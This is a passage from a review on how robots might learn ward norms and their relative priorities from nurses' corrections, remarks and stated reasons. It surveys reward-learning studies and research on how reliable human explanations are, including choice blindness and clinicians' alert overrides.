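Before large language models were widely available, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a learner that accepts free-form comments. It splits each comment into a sentiment, which is a number for how positive the comment is, and the features the comment concerns. It then looks for weights that would explain the sentiment:

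sentiment = sum of (feature × weight) + random error

How the learner finds the relevant features depends on the kind of comment. For "Good job", it uses the features of what it has just done. For "Top left would have been better", it uses the features of what it would have found in the top left. "I think yellow is bad" names the feature directly.

Sumers and colleagues collected comments by pairing 208 people in a game. One player steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds at a time, collecting coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The other could see the values and sent messages between rounds. General praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions of good or bad features in about a third, and advice about what to have done instead in only 6%.

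Another 148 people taught three versions of the artificial learner. The literal version used only what the comments said, and reached 34.7% of the highest possible score on average. A small neural network trained on the human games reached 35.0%. A "pragmatic" version also assumed that a comment without any evident sentiment is mild praise, and that features the teacher leaves out are not worth pursuing. It reached 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

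These assumptions suit a game in which teachers mostly name the shapes they want. On the ward, the learner would probably take "Quiet matters more than speed here" as mild praise of both, because it assigns one sentiment to the whole comment and cannot represent a comparison. It would count "People are asleep" against speed only because the nurse didn't mention speed.

The learner would probably take "You missed the turning" as criticism of what it had just done, and lower the weights of everything along its route. It has no category for an error in carrying out a good plan. Its weighted sum could represent a trade-off between two norms, but it treats every comment as evidence of what the teacher values. It also treats all comments as equally reliable, although some teachers in the first experiment misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages. The neural network also mishandled comments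 that named a feature in order to criticise it. Such comments were rare in the games, but they would matter for prohibitions.

In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) used GPT-4 to interpret comments. Their participants watched pairs of short videos in which a robot moved between three people towards a star, and chose the video they preferred. Half could also write down why. From each reason, GPT-4 extracted the features it concerned, whether the robot had done well on each, and whether the feature's value was high or low. For example, it interpreted "moved at a slower pace" as praise for low speed. A program then found the slowest stretch of the preferred video and trained the reward function to score that stretch higher.

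Letting people explain their choices addresses a weakness of plain preferences. Somebody who prefers video B may like the robot's distance from the people, its speed or its route, and the choice alone doesn't show which. In the experiment, 40 people made 800 choices and could add a reason to half of them. People who had a preference gave a reason for it 61% of the time. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on choices alone.

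GPT-4 agreed with a human reader on which features the writer mentioned in 86% of cases, on whether the robot had done well in 77%, and on whether the value was high or low in 80%. Of the features it reported, 11.5% were ones the writer had never mentioned. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, but the pattern of its mistakes is still interesting. It misread speed most often. Holk and colleagues suggest that this is because the participants' two aims conflicted on speed, which helped the robot reach its goal but made the people around it less safe.

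Holk and colleagues record each feature separately, so if a person wrote that safety matters more than speed, the comparison would be lost. "High" and "low" describe the robot's speed, not how much the writer cared about it, and the researchers set in advance how strongly a reason affects training. To get a robot that put safety first, they trained it on the safety features alone. It kept a greater distance from people than the robot trained on choices, but the researchers had chosen that priority themselves.

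PREDILECT also has no label for a mistaken choice. Participants could decline to choose or leave the text box empty, but if someone wrote that she had clicked on the wrong video, her choice would have stayed in the data. In separate simulations, Holk and colleagues made 10% of the choices wrong and the learner still did well, which shows that it can tolerate some random mistakes but not that it can recognise them.

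### Every input as an improvement

Some learners use no language but combine several kinds of behaviour. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) assume that each kind of input a person gives is better than the alternatives. If she guides the robot through a whole task, the path she shows should score higher than slightly altered versions of it. If she corrects part of a path, the new part should score higher than both the old part and altered versions of the new one. If she ranks two paths, the first should score higher than the second. This last assumption is weaker, since she may think both paths are bad. They train a neural network to assign scores that satisfy as many of these comparisons as possible.

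Fifteen people taught a robot arm one of three tasks: to carry a cup close to a table, to keep away from the person, or to scoop with a cup and pour it out. The robot generally came closer to the intended path when it learned from two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings than when it used three other methods with six inputs. In simulations, combining all three kinds of input worked better than using only one or two.

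The network starts without any list of features. Simulations with an older kind of learner show why this helps when a designer has forgotten one. That learner's fixed list contained only distance from the goal, so when people corrected it for something else, such as tilting a cup, it treated the correction as information about distance. The ward robot would make the same mistake if nobody had given it a feature for noise. The only recorded effect of the nurse's push would be a two-minute delay, so the weight on delay would go from −1 to −0.8. The robot would infer that she didn't much mind late medicine, and it would learn nothing about quiet.

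When the designer had supplied all the relevant features, the network did no better than learners that used a fixed list, and on some tasks it did worse. Another disadvantage for norm learning is that it scores each situation the robot passes through but has no separate weights for quiet and promptness, so users have to infer from the paths it scores highest which norm it ranks higher.

Mehta and Losey assume that people who make the effort to correct a robot are showing it a better way to do the task. If the nurse stumbles against the robot, the robot will therefore learn to score the passage above the corridor and above slightly different ways of entering the passage. Other inputs may outweigh the accident later, but the method can't identify it as an accident. Adding words would solve this only if a remark could remove a comparison from the training data.

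### Reprimands that contain a rule

A robot can also store what it learns from a remark as an explicit rule instead of a weight. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) built a robot that does this in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*. In their example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told it that the mug belongs to Casey, that it should not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. Knowing the reason lets the robot turn a command about one mug into a rule about Casey's things. "People are asleep" could work in the same way on the ward. It would give the condition for a rule, "don't use the main corridor if people are asleep", but would not indicate how much noise matters.

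The robot can also work out rules from examples. In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, it had to learn not to throw away anything that somebody owned, not to pick up one particular person's blocks and not to collect red ones. When it knew who owned every block and received a verdict on each, the rules it formed predicted 99.5% of permissions correctly. With verdicts on a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, they predicted 76.1%. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%. When told to throw everything away and corrected after each mistake, the robot made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for one that never learned. On a real robot, "No Baxter, that's mine!" was enough to stop it from throwing away that object and others it predicted belonged to the same person.

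An unexpected prohibition raises a question for this robot like the one about the missed turning. Suppose it believes that nobody owns a certain block, and somebody forbids it to throw the block away. Either its rules or its belief about the owner may be wrong. Tan and colleagues use a threshold to decide which to revise. If more than 10% of the instructions so far contradict the rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and infers that somebody probably owns the block.

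The threshold is crude, but it lets the robot attribute a correction to a fact it didn't know, which the weight-based learners above cannot do. It doesn't allow for mistakes by the speaker, so if a person points at the wrong block, the robot either changes the block's owner in its records or counts the correction toward a new rule.

The robot's rules only forbid actions, and it may do anything else. It can always comply with all of them by doing nothing, so it never faces a norm conflict as this report defines one. The system cannot express a duty to act, such as "Bring urgent medicine at once." Tan and colleagues leave conflicting norms to later work and suggest borrowing Kasenberg and Scheutz's methods. When somebody permits an action that a rule forbids, the robot narrows the rule or records an exception, rather than ranking one rule above another as Baum and colleagues' agent does after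 an objection.

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that learns from sentences and records separately how common a behaviour is and whether it is permissible. "Trolleys often rattle past here at night" goes in the first record, and "You shouldn't make noise at night" goes in the second. This separation would help with repeated errors. A robot with such records could see noisy trolleys every night without concluding that the ward allows them, whereas several of the learners that rely on observation would treat the noise as permitted because it is common.

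The system can also represent contradictory testimony, because it can leave part of its belief unassigned when it doesn't fully trust a speaker. Suppose a nurse says that noise is impermissible, and the robot commits 0.8 of its belief to her claim. A visitor says that noise is optional, and the robot commits 0.5 to his. The rule for combining evidence leaves 0.67 on "impermissible", 0.17 on "optional" and 0.17 unassigned. This method handles disagreement between speakers about one norm, but it doesn't rank two norms that a single speaker accepts.

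### Language models that select features

In the systems published since 2025, language models interpret remarks alongside what the person is doing. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide which parts of a scene matter in a demonstration. A person guides a robot arm carrying a mug past a table, a laptop and another person, and gives an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model then produces a mask, a list that marks each of 19 measurements of the scene as relevant or irrelevant. For this instruction, it should mark only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant.

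The learner keeps the measurements that the mask marks as irrelevant, because the mask may be wrong. During training, it changes each of them at random and penalises the reward function if its score changes as a result. The reward function gradually stops depending on these measurements, unless the demonstrations provide strong evidence that they matter. Hwang and colleagues report that their method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine demonstrations with language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

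This is a good solution to the problem of irrelevant features, but the tests contain no rankings. The researchers simulated people who cared about up to five things, such as the mug's distance from the laptop or the angle at which the robot held the mug. Each had a weight of 1, −1 or zero, which gives 242 possible preferences. A simulated person could want the mug near the table and far from the laptop. These wishes would conflict if the laptop stood on the table, but the person would always give them equal weight, so the experiments can't show whether the learner would notice if someone cared more about one than the other.

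A second language model makes vague instructions specific. If the person says only "Stay away", the model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to the goal and proposes an instruction that would explain the difference. If the arm kept clear of the table, the model may propose "Stay away from the table". When several instructions fit, the model returns them all and the learner trains on each.

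This step makes mistakes harder to recognise because it assumes that the person had a reason for every notable departure from the shortest path. If her elbow slipped and the arm swung away from the table, the language model might well produce a wish that explains the swing. Hwang and colleagues do model people as noisy, so a poor demonstration is less probable than a good one, not impossible. But the instruction that the language model writes for a slip still enters the training data, with no record that it was a guess about an accident.

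*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the worked case. It combines physical corrections with whatever the person says at the time, and updates the reward function during the task. A language model extracts from each remark a mask and a "preference shift", an estimate of how the person's preferences differ from what the robot assumed. In a robotic manipulation task and a driving simulator, this reduced error in the learned reward function by more than 70% compared with learning from corrections alone or from simpler combinations of corrections and language. Participants found the system easier to understand and more collaborative, and preferred the behaviour it learned.

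The preference shift could give a ranking somewhere to go. Return to the robot that starts with −1 for noise and −3 for delay, and suppose that its language model translates "Quiet matters more than speed here" into weights of −2 and −1. One push by itself gives −1.3 and −2.8. If the robot averages the two estimates and trusts the remark three times as much as the push, it gets −1.83 for noise and −1.45 for delay. It has learnt after one correction what three corrections failed to teach it before. (The numbers are invented, and this is only one simple way to combine the two sources.)

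However, the nurse ranked noise above delay but gave no numbers. The language model had to choose the weights 2 and 1, and it could as easily have chosen 10 and 1. With weights of 10 and 1, the robot would take a nine-minute detour to avoid a minute of noise, which her remark does not support. A more careful robot would use the remark to rule out every pair of weights in which delay outweighs noise, and use her corrections to narrow down the rest.

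For "You missed the turning", a mask that marks every feature as irrelevant would leave all the weights unchanged. Abi Nader and colleagues' system could therefore represent a mistake indirectly, provided that the language model recognises one. Their main results concern the accuracy of the learned rewards, and if people make few mistakes, a system can score well on that measure without separating mistakes from trade-offs. An empty mask also discards the useful information that the robot's navigation needs attention. The results do not show whether the system gets a stated ranking right when two norms conflict. A direct test would pair each of the three remarks with the same push and compare the resulting weights.

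### Moving the patients instead of the robot

Besides interpreting words better, changing how a person gives a correction can also make it less ambiguous. Ngui and colleagues point out that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They propose that the person instead leave the robot's path unchanged and move the objects in a virtual copy of the scene until the path is acceptable. If she moves only the laptop, the laptop must be what bothered her.

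In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop and only the laptop mattered. None of the learners could infer this from corrections to the robot's path, but one could from edits in which the laptop moved away. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it is still unknown whether ordinary users would make such clear ones.

Ngui and colleagues also suggest that an edit could show how much a preference matters, if the person stops exactly where the path becomes acceptable. They have not yet tried to recover weights this way, but the ward example shows how it might work. The nurse sees a simulation of the robot in the main corridor and drags the beds away from it until she would no longer send it through the passage. Suppose the corridor now exposes patients to only 1.5 more minutes of noise than the passage and is still two minutes faster. If she is indifferent between the two routes at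 that point, 1.5 minutes of noise are as bad as two minutes of delay, so quiet weighs 1.33 times as much as promptness.

Her original push showed only that this ratio was above 0.67, and her remark that quiet matters more than speed showed only that it was above 1. The edit gives a single figure, consistent with both. But the robot can't tell from the edit whether she slipped. If she lets go of a bed too early, the robot will calculate a different ratio just as confidently, unless she says she didn't mean to leave it there.

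## Checks of stated reasons against independent evidence

A robot that gives noise a higher weight because a nurse said "People are asleep" assumes that she pushed it for that reason. The numerical ward example made the weaker assumption that people defend a mistake 30% of the time, but that figure was invented. To find out how often a stated reason is the real one, a researcher has to know the real reason without relying on what the person says. In the laboratory, psychologists can know it because they arrange the cause themselves. Hospital reviewers can't do that, and they usually check whether a doctor's reason was a good one, not whether it was the real one.

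### What people say influenced them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

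The paper collects many results of this kind and argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In most of the paper's own studies, researchers change one factor for some participants, compare their responses with those of the others, and ask participants what difference they think the factor made. Participants sometimes overlook a real influence and sometimes report one that had no detectable effect. Students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" were twice as likely to give related answers later, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They explained that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. Other students watched a film while a power saw ran outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

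According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly have caused it, using theories they share with those around them. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long application for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four scales and said how each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who had not read the application predicted how such facts would affect their own judgments.

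| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and the actual effects | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of her intelligence but were wrong about what had affected their other ratings. Nisbett and Wilson explain that people learn from their culture what should count as a sign of intelligence. They learn less from it about how to judge sympathy, and few suspect that they rate somebody more favourably when they expect to meet her. The outsiders were about as accurate as the participants on every scale, so having made the judgments gave participants no advantage in explaining them.

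We could test the nurse's answer in the same way, by asking a colleague who was at home that night to guess why she made noise. If the colleague also says "bed nine needed this straight away", the nurse's answer may come from a shared theory of why nurses make noise, which would make it weak evidence of what moved her. It would still be evidence of what people on the ward accept as a reason, and that may be more useful to a robot learning the community's norms than one nurse's psychology.

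Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows what she was paying attention to, and knows her own feelings and plans better than observers do. An honest excuse is usually a report of this kind. "I thought this was the quiet one" reports a belief, and "I meant to take the other" reports a plan. A justification is a stronger claim, because it is about which consideration produced the act. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a sincere nurse should be better at telling the robot whether she chose the noise than at telling it why. They do not draw this conclusion, and a nurse who lies could still mislead the robot.

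Nisbett and Wilson's results also don't give a general error rate, because they say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that another influence a participant named may have mattered more than the one the researchers varied. They also suggest that shoppers may have held off on the early pairs of stockings in favour of later ones. A shopper who then said that the last pair seemed best would have reported her judgment correctly and missed only its cause.

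The best-known opponents of this view were Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports as data, especially those given during a task. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Both sides agree that delay makes reports worse. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as people forget what was present at the time. The robot should therefore ask for explanations in the corridor rather than wait until the end of the shift.

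### Defending an answer one did not give

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap what a person chose for something else and ask her to explain the choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the first such experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had.

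Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half of the participants rated general principles and half rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email. Some of the statements were printed on a slip lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements beside the participants' own ratings. Participants then read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explained their ratings. Before each explanation, the experimenter summed up the rating ("so you do agree that ...?") to prevent misunderstandings.

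| | General principles | Current issues |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the reversed answer at once | 33.8% | 48.6% |
| Said afterwards that something had seemed wrong | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Never noticed | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The percentages are shares of reversed answers, excluding neutral ratings, which a reversal can't change. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers then judged which side each explanation supported. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that at least one explanation argued for the opposite of the participant's own view.

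One of the general principles was that protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important than promoting their welfare, and the hidden version reversed this ranking. Hall and colleagues found no difference between statements in how often participants corrected them, so participants apparently accepted a reversed priority about as readily as any other reversed opinion. A robot listening to their arguments would have learnt the wrong ranking.

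The experiment also comes close to measuring how often people justify something they did by mistake, a figure that was invented for the ward example. A reversed answer is something the participant did not choose, like a trolley taken by mistake. Participants who noticed the reversal said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, which is an excuse. Those who didn't notice usually gave a justification. When explaining their answers, participants accepted 66% of the reversed principles and 51% of the reversed issues. If nurses justified their errors 60% of the time, a justification would raise the robot's belief only about half as much as it did in the ward example.

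That figure is probably too high for a ward. A nurse can hear her trolley, while a participant had only a sheet of paper with her own rating on it, and most people assume that what is written on paper doesn't change. Participants with stronger views on a statement noticed reversals more often, as did politically active participants when the statements were about current issues. A night nurse is similarly familiar with the quiet rule. But participants still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9, and those who described their moral convictions as strong noticed no more often than others.

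Hall and colleagues consider two objections to the result, that an opinion its owner fails to recognise was never real, or that the scale failed to capture it. They resist both because either would also disqualify most other surveys. This is a fair reply, although it defends survey research more than it explains the participants. Explanations of unaltered answers in the experiment mostly supported those answers, but nobody knows whether the reasons had produced the answers or came afterwards.

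The basic effect seems robust. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that other researchers have replicated it in various domains, and *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* applied the method to politics on a larger scale. Researchers disagree more about what the effect implies about ordinary explanations. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford challenges the broader claim that people regularly invent reasons for what they have done.

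### When an invented reason is still informative

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that reasons can contain useful information even when people make them up after acting. He defines rationalisation as constructing the beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational, and then adopting them. He calls the result a useful fiction. Instinct, habit or conformity to a norm may have produced the action without any reasoning, but evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so the actions they produce tend to be sensible.

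One of his examples comes from Fiji, where custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of this seafood is toxic and especially risky for infants, but mothers generally avoid it because of the custom, without knowing about the toxins. If a mother asks herself why she avoids a fish and concludes that it must be dangerous, she is mistaken about her motive, but the fish is in fact dangerous. She can then also keep it away from sick relatives, whom the custom doesn't cover.

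Something similar could happen on the ward. Over the years, the nurse's managers have complained about late medicine and ignored the noise, so she now reaches for the nearest trolley out of habit whenever a drug is urgent. At 2 a.m. she does this without weighing medicine against quiet. When the robot asks why, she says that medicine matters more than quiet. Her answer is false as an account of her thinking, but it may accurately describe the priorities of the managers who trained the habit into her. The robot could therefore use it to learn the ward's norms, but not to learn why she acted.

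The argument does not extend to errors. Cushman points out that if actions came only from sound reasoning or outright mistakes, rationalising them would be harmful, because it would turn a mistake in action into a mistaken belief or desire. A nurse who takes the wrong trolley in the dark and then persuades herself that she was in a hurry has not drawn on any habit or custom, so her reason contains no useful information about the ward. The robot therefore cannot use an invented reason to find out whether the noise was an error, because it has to know that before it can judge whether the reason is informative.

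Some replies to Cushman emphasise the harms of rationalisation. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) argues that it exposes people to delusion and makes the picture of the world they use for planning less accurate. *Rationalization is a suboptimal defense mechanism associated with clinical and forensic problems* (2020) links it to poorer emotional development and to crimes from shoplifting to murder. Neither objection refutes Cushman, since he claims a benefit only on average and expects failures in particular cases. The objections matter more to a listener, who has to judge one statement at a time. However useful rationalisation is in general, a shoplifter's explanation that the shop can afford it is a poor guide to anybody's norms.

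Cushman also accepts that people sometimes invent reasons to persuade others. Someone who might be blamed may falsely claim good motives or innocent ignorance. His account of useful fictions covers reasons that people come to believe, and it gives a robot no grounds for trusting reasons they invent to persuade the manager.

### Doctors who must say why

Hospitals collect many stated reasons for breaking rules. Their computer systems remind doctors of guidelines and warn them about risky prescriptions, and many let doctors record why they didn't follow the advice. Reviewers can later compare these reasons with the patients' records.

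In 2010, Stephen Persell and colleagues at Northwestern University published a study of 650 exceptions that doctors at one centre had recorded over seven months. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, the exceptions concerned 16 quality measures for heart disease, diabetes and preventive care, such as screening. A panel of fellow doctors reviewed them. In 5.5% of cases, the doctor had used the form for something other than a medical reason. The panel judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain.

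The result varied with the kind of rule. Only two of the inappropriate exceptions concerned preventive services, compared with 334 appropriate ones. Ten concerned diabetes and seven concerned coronary heart disease. In 78 cases, the doctor said the patient didn't have the diagnosis that had triggered the reminder, and the panel seems to have disagreed with about one in ten of these. A robot could check a factual reason like this in the same way, by looking up whether bed nine was due any medicine at 2 a.m.

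Reviewers have been less satisfied in studies of medication warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, note that doctors often override these warnings, which raises concerns about patient safety. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, reviewers examined 496 overridden drug interaction warnings and judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate because the combination put the patient at risk, for example of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, or made a drug less effective. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covers drug warnings for patients with weak kidneys, reviewers applied fixed criteria to the medical records and mostly accepted overrides when the patient's kidney function had dropped only temporarily.

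| What doctors departed from | Cases reviewed | Share judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Quality measures (Cardiovascular Business) | 614 | 93.6% |
| Drug-interaction warnings (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*) | 496 | At most 68% |
| Kidney warnings (*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*) | 289 | 29.4% |

These percentages can't serve as estimates of honesty. Reviewers decide whether an override was medically defensible, and their verdict would be the same whatever had gone through the doctor's mind. Suppose that a doctor dismisses an interaction warning and selects "patient has already tolerated combination" from a menu. Four things may have happened:

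| | This was why she went ahead | She went ahead for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had tolerated both drugs | She remembered that he had | She was in a hurry, and the menu item happened to be true |
| The patient had never taken them together | She confused him with another patient | She was in a hurry and picked any item |

Reviewers can use the patient's record to separate the rows but not the columns, which are what a norm learner needs to separate. The doctor in a hurry at the top right passes the review, and a robot that trusted the verdict would wrongly conclude that she had weighed the patient's history against the warning. The confused doctor at the bottom left fails the review because she got a fact wrong, but her answer does reveal her priorities, since she would prescribe the drugs together for a patient who had tolerated them.

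The records also combine justifications with excuses. *From exception to insight* (2026) lists typical reasons why a hospital may miss a quality target: the patient refused the procedure, arrived too late for it to help, or had other illnesses that made the standard treatment unsuitable. Following the guideline would conflict with the patient's right to decide in the first case and with his safety in the third. The second case is an excuse, because the hospital could no longer help, so it isn't evidence of how the hospital ranks its norms. A reviewer could call all three exceptions appropriate.

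### Why the laboratory and the clinic differ

People usually seem wrong about their reasons in experiments and right about them at work, but much of this contrast comes from the different questions the studies asked. Nisbett and Wilson's participants also gave good reasons. Knit and sheerness are sensible grounds for choosing stockings, and a panel of clothing experts would have approved of them. The researchers could reject these reasons because they knew that the stockings were identical, whereas nobody has that kind of knowledge about a doctor's prescription.

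Some of the difference may be real, however. Nisbett and Wilson predict accurate reports wherever a culture or profession states clearly which facts should lead to which decision, especially where people get regular feedback on whether they are following the rules. They expect university admissions officers and car mechanics to describe their criteria fairly well. Doctors should do well too, because medicine has written guidelines and long training. A nurse on a hospital ward at night is a mixed case, because she has been trained to judge how urgent a drug is, but probably nobody has taught her how many minutes of noise prompt delivery justifies.

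Nisbett and Wilson add that such accuracy would show only that professionals can recite their rules. This is not a problem for the robot, because if the nurse describes the rule she learnt and also follows it, her description is useful whether or not she found it by introspection. But then the robot could have asked her for the rule at any time, without waiting for her to break one.

Incentives may also matter. According to Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified*, the share of appropriate exceptions might not be as high at other sites or where doctors' pay depends on the measures. A doctor who loses money for every missed target has a reason to find exceptions. The nurse facing a reprimand is in a similar position. In the extreme case, a speaker always justifies herself, and her answers carry no information.

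The way a system collects reasons could also explain why doctors did better on quality measures than on drug warnings. A doctor makes an effort to record an exception to a guideline, while a drug warning interrupts her while she is prescribing. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings. They gave no reason for 13% of these overrides and wrote one in their own words for 0.6%. A robot that offered the nurse a menu of reasons after every noisy delivery might get answers of the same quality. But the reviewers in these studies also used different standards, so the comparison is only suggestive.

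### Consistency across cases

A robot can check the nurse's answer against her behaviour, even though it can't observe her thoughts. If she accepts the noise because the medicine is urgent, she should take the noisy trolley more often when the medicine is urgent than when it isn't. Suppose the robot has records of ten urgent nights and ten routine ones. If she took the noisy trolley on nine urgent nights and one routine night, the records fit her reason. If she took it on nine urgent nights and eight routine ones, urgency made little difference, and she may take that trolley because it is nearer.

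The robot can also use these records to test an excuse. Genuine mix-ups should be more common when the light is poor, and about equally common whatever the trolley is carrying. If her "mistakes" happen mainly on urgent nights, some of them are probably choices, although hurrying also causes real mistakes. The robot has to separate causes that occur together. If she is usually running late on urgent nights, it needs some nights when she is late with routine medicine to tell whether she is responding to the urgency or to being late.

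Researchers have applied this test to professional judgment. Nisbett and Wilson summarise a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality-test scores and stockbrokers assessed shares from financial indicators. The professionals said how heavily they relied on each score or indicator, and researchers estimated the actual weights by regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce a series of judgments. Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies between the stated and estimated weights in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all of the studies also found some agreement, which was rare in the research they reviewed.

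These weights were for evidence rather than norms, but a robot could use the same procedure. It would estimate norm weights from the nurse's deliveries, ask her for her priorities, and compare the two. Nisbett and Wilson recommend also asking each person what weights an average colleague uses, a control that would help here too. If the nurse's answer to that question predicts her behaviour as well as her account of her own weights does, her account adds no information specific to her. No study appears to have used consistency to distinguish deliberate norm violations from errors.

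### Asking whether she would do it again

A robot could also ask the nurse whether she would do the same again. It should ask in two ways, because a mistake made out of ignorance looks like a choice until the person learns what she didn't know.

| What happened | Again, knowing only what she knew then? | Again, knowing what she knows now? |
|---|---|---|
| She accepted the noise for the sake of urgent medicine | Yes | Yes |
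| She took the wrong trolley by mistake | No, she meant to take the other | No |
| Nobody had told her about the quiet rule | Yes | No |
| The label said "urgent", but the medicine was routine | Yes | No |
| The ward had no quiet trolley | Yes | Yes |

The two questions let the robot identify a slip, but not distinguish between the other cases. A nurse who trusted a wrong label made a trade-off on false information, and her choice still shows how she ranks the norms. Her answers would be the same if she hadn't known the rule, so the robot has to ask what she has learnt since. To tell whether she lacked a quiet trolley or made a trade-off, it can ask what she would have done if an equally fast, quiet trolley had been beside her. If she would have taken it, the robot still has to find out whether she considered leaving the medicine until morning.

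There seems to be no published evidence that this test works for norm violations, and some of Nisbett and Wilson's findings are a reason for caution. People are not much better at predicting what would affect them than at explaining what did. In one study, participants read a distressing passage from a novel, with or without a description of a messy crib. The description did not change the emotional impact they reported. Yet most people who had read it said it had increased the impact, and people who had not read it predicted that it would. The nurse may likewise answer a hypothetical question using the same theory that produced her original reason.

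In Persell and colleagues' study, reviewers told doctors about problems with their exceptions, and the doctors then changed the patient's treatment in eight of 19 cases. This is a rough natural test of whether the doctors had been mistaken, since a mistaken doctor should change course on learning a new fact. But some who changed the treatment may have given in to the reviewers, and those who changed nothing may have disagreed or not got round to it.

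### Checking later conduct

Some reasons include a promise. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", which doctors selected for 44% of the overrides. A doctor who gives this reason is claiming that she can prescribe the drugs and still keep the patient safe, and that the two norms therefore hardly conflict. A hospital could check whether she ordered the blood tests. If she never did, the robot should not treat her statement as a sincere account of how she weighed the risk, though she may have meant it and forgotten.

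*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* shows that doctors' later behavior can correct the record of how they responded to a warning. Many who had seemed to heed a warning prescribed the same drug again soon afterwards, so the researchers counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A learner that saw only the first response would have concluded that these doctors gave the warning priority. The study examined what doctors did but did not test whether their stated reasons were true.

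Later conduct can also make a false reason look true. Cushman reports that people who choose one of two objects later rate it higher and choose it more often. Taya and colleagues describe the same tendency when choices are swapped. People explain why they picked an option they had actually rejected, and moments later they come to prefer it. If the nurse takes the noisy trolley by mistake, says that medicine comes first and comes to believe it, she may put medicine first from then on. The robot would see twenty nights that fit her explanation and wrongly conclude that she took the noisy trolley on purpose the first night. A reprimand can mislead the robot in the other direction, because a nurse who does rank medicine higher may fetch the quiet trolley for a month to avoid another reprimand.

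The deliveries she made before anyone asked her to explain don't have this problem, because her answer can't have influenced them. A robot that has been keeping records in the corridor could first check her reason against those deliveries, then use the later ones to learn what she values now.
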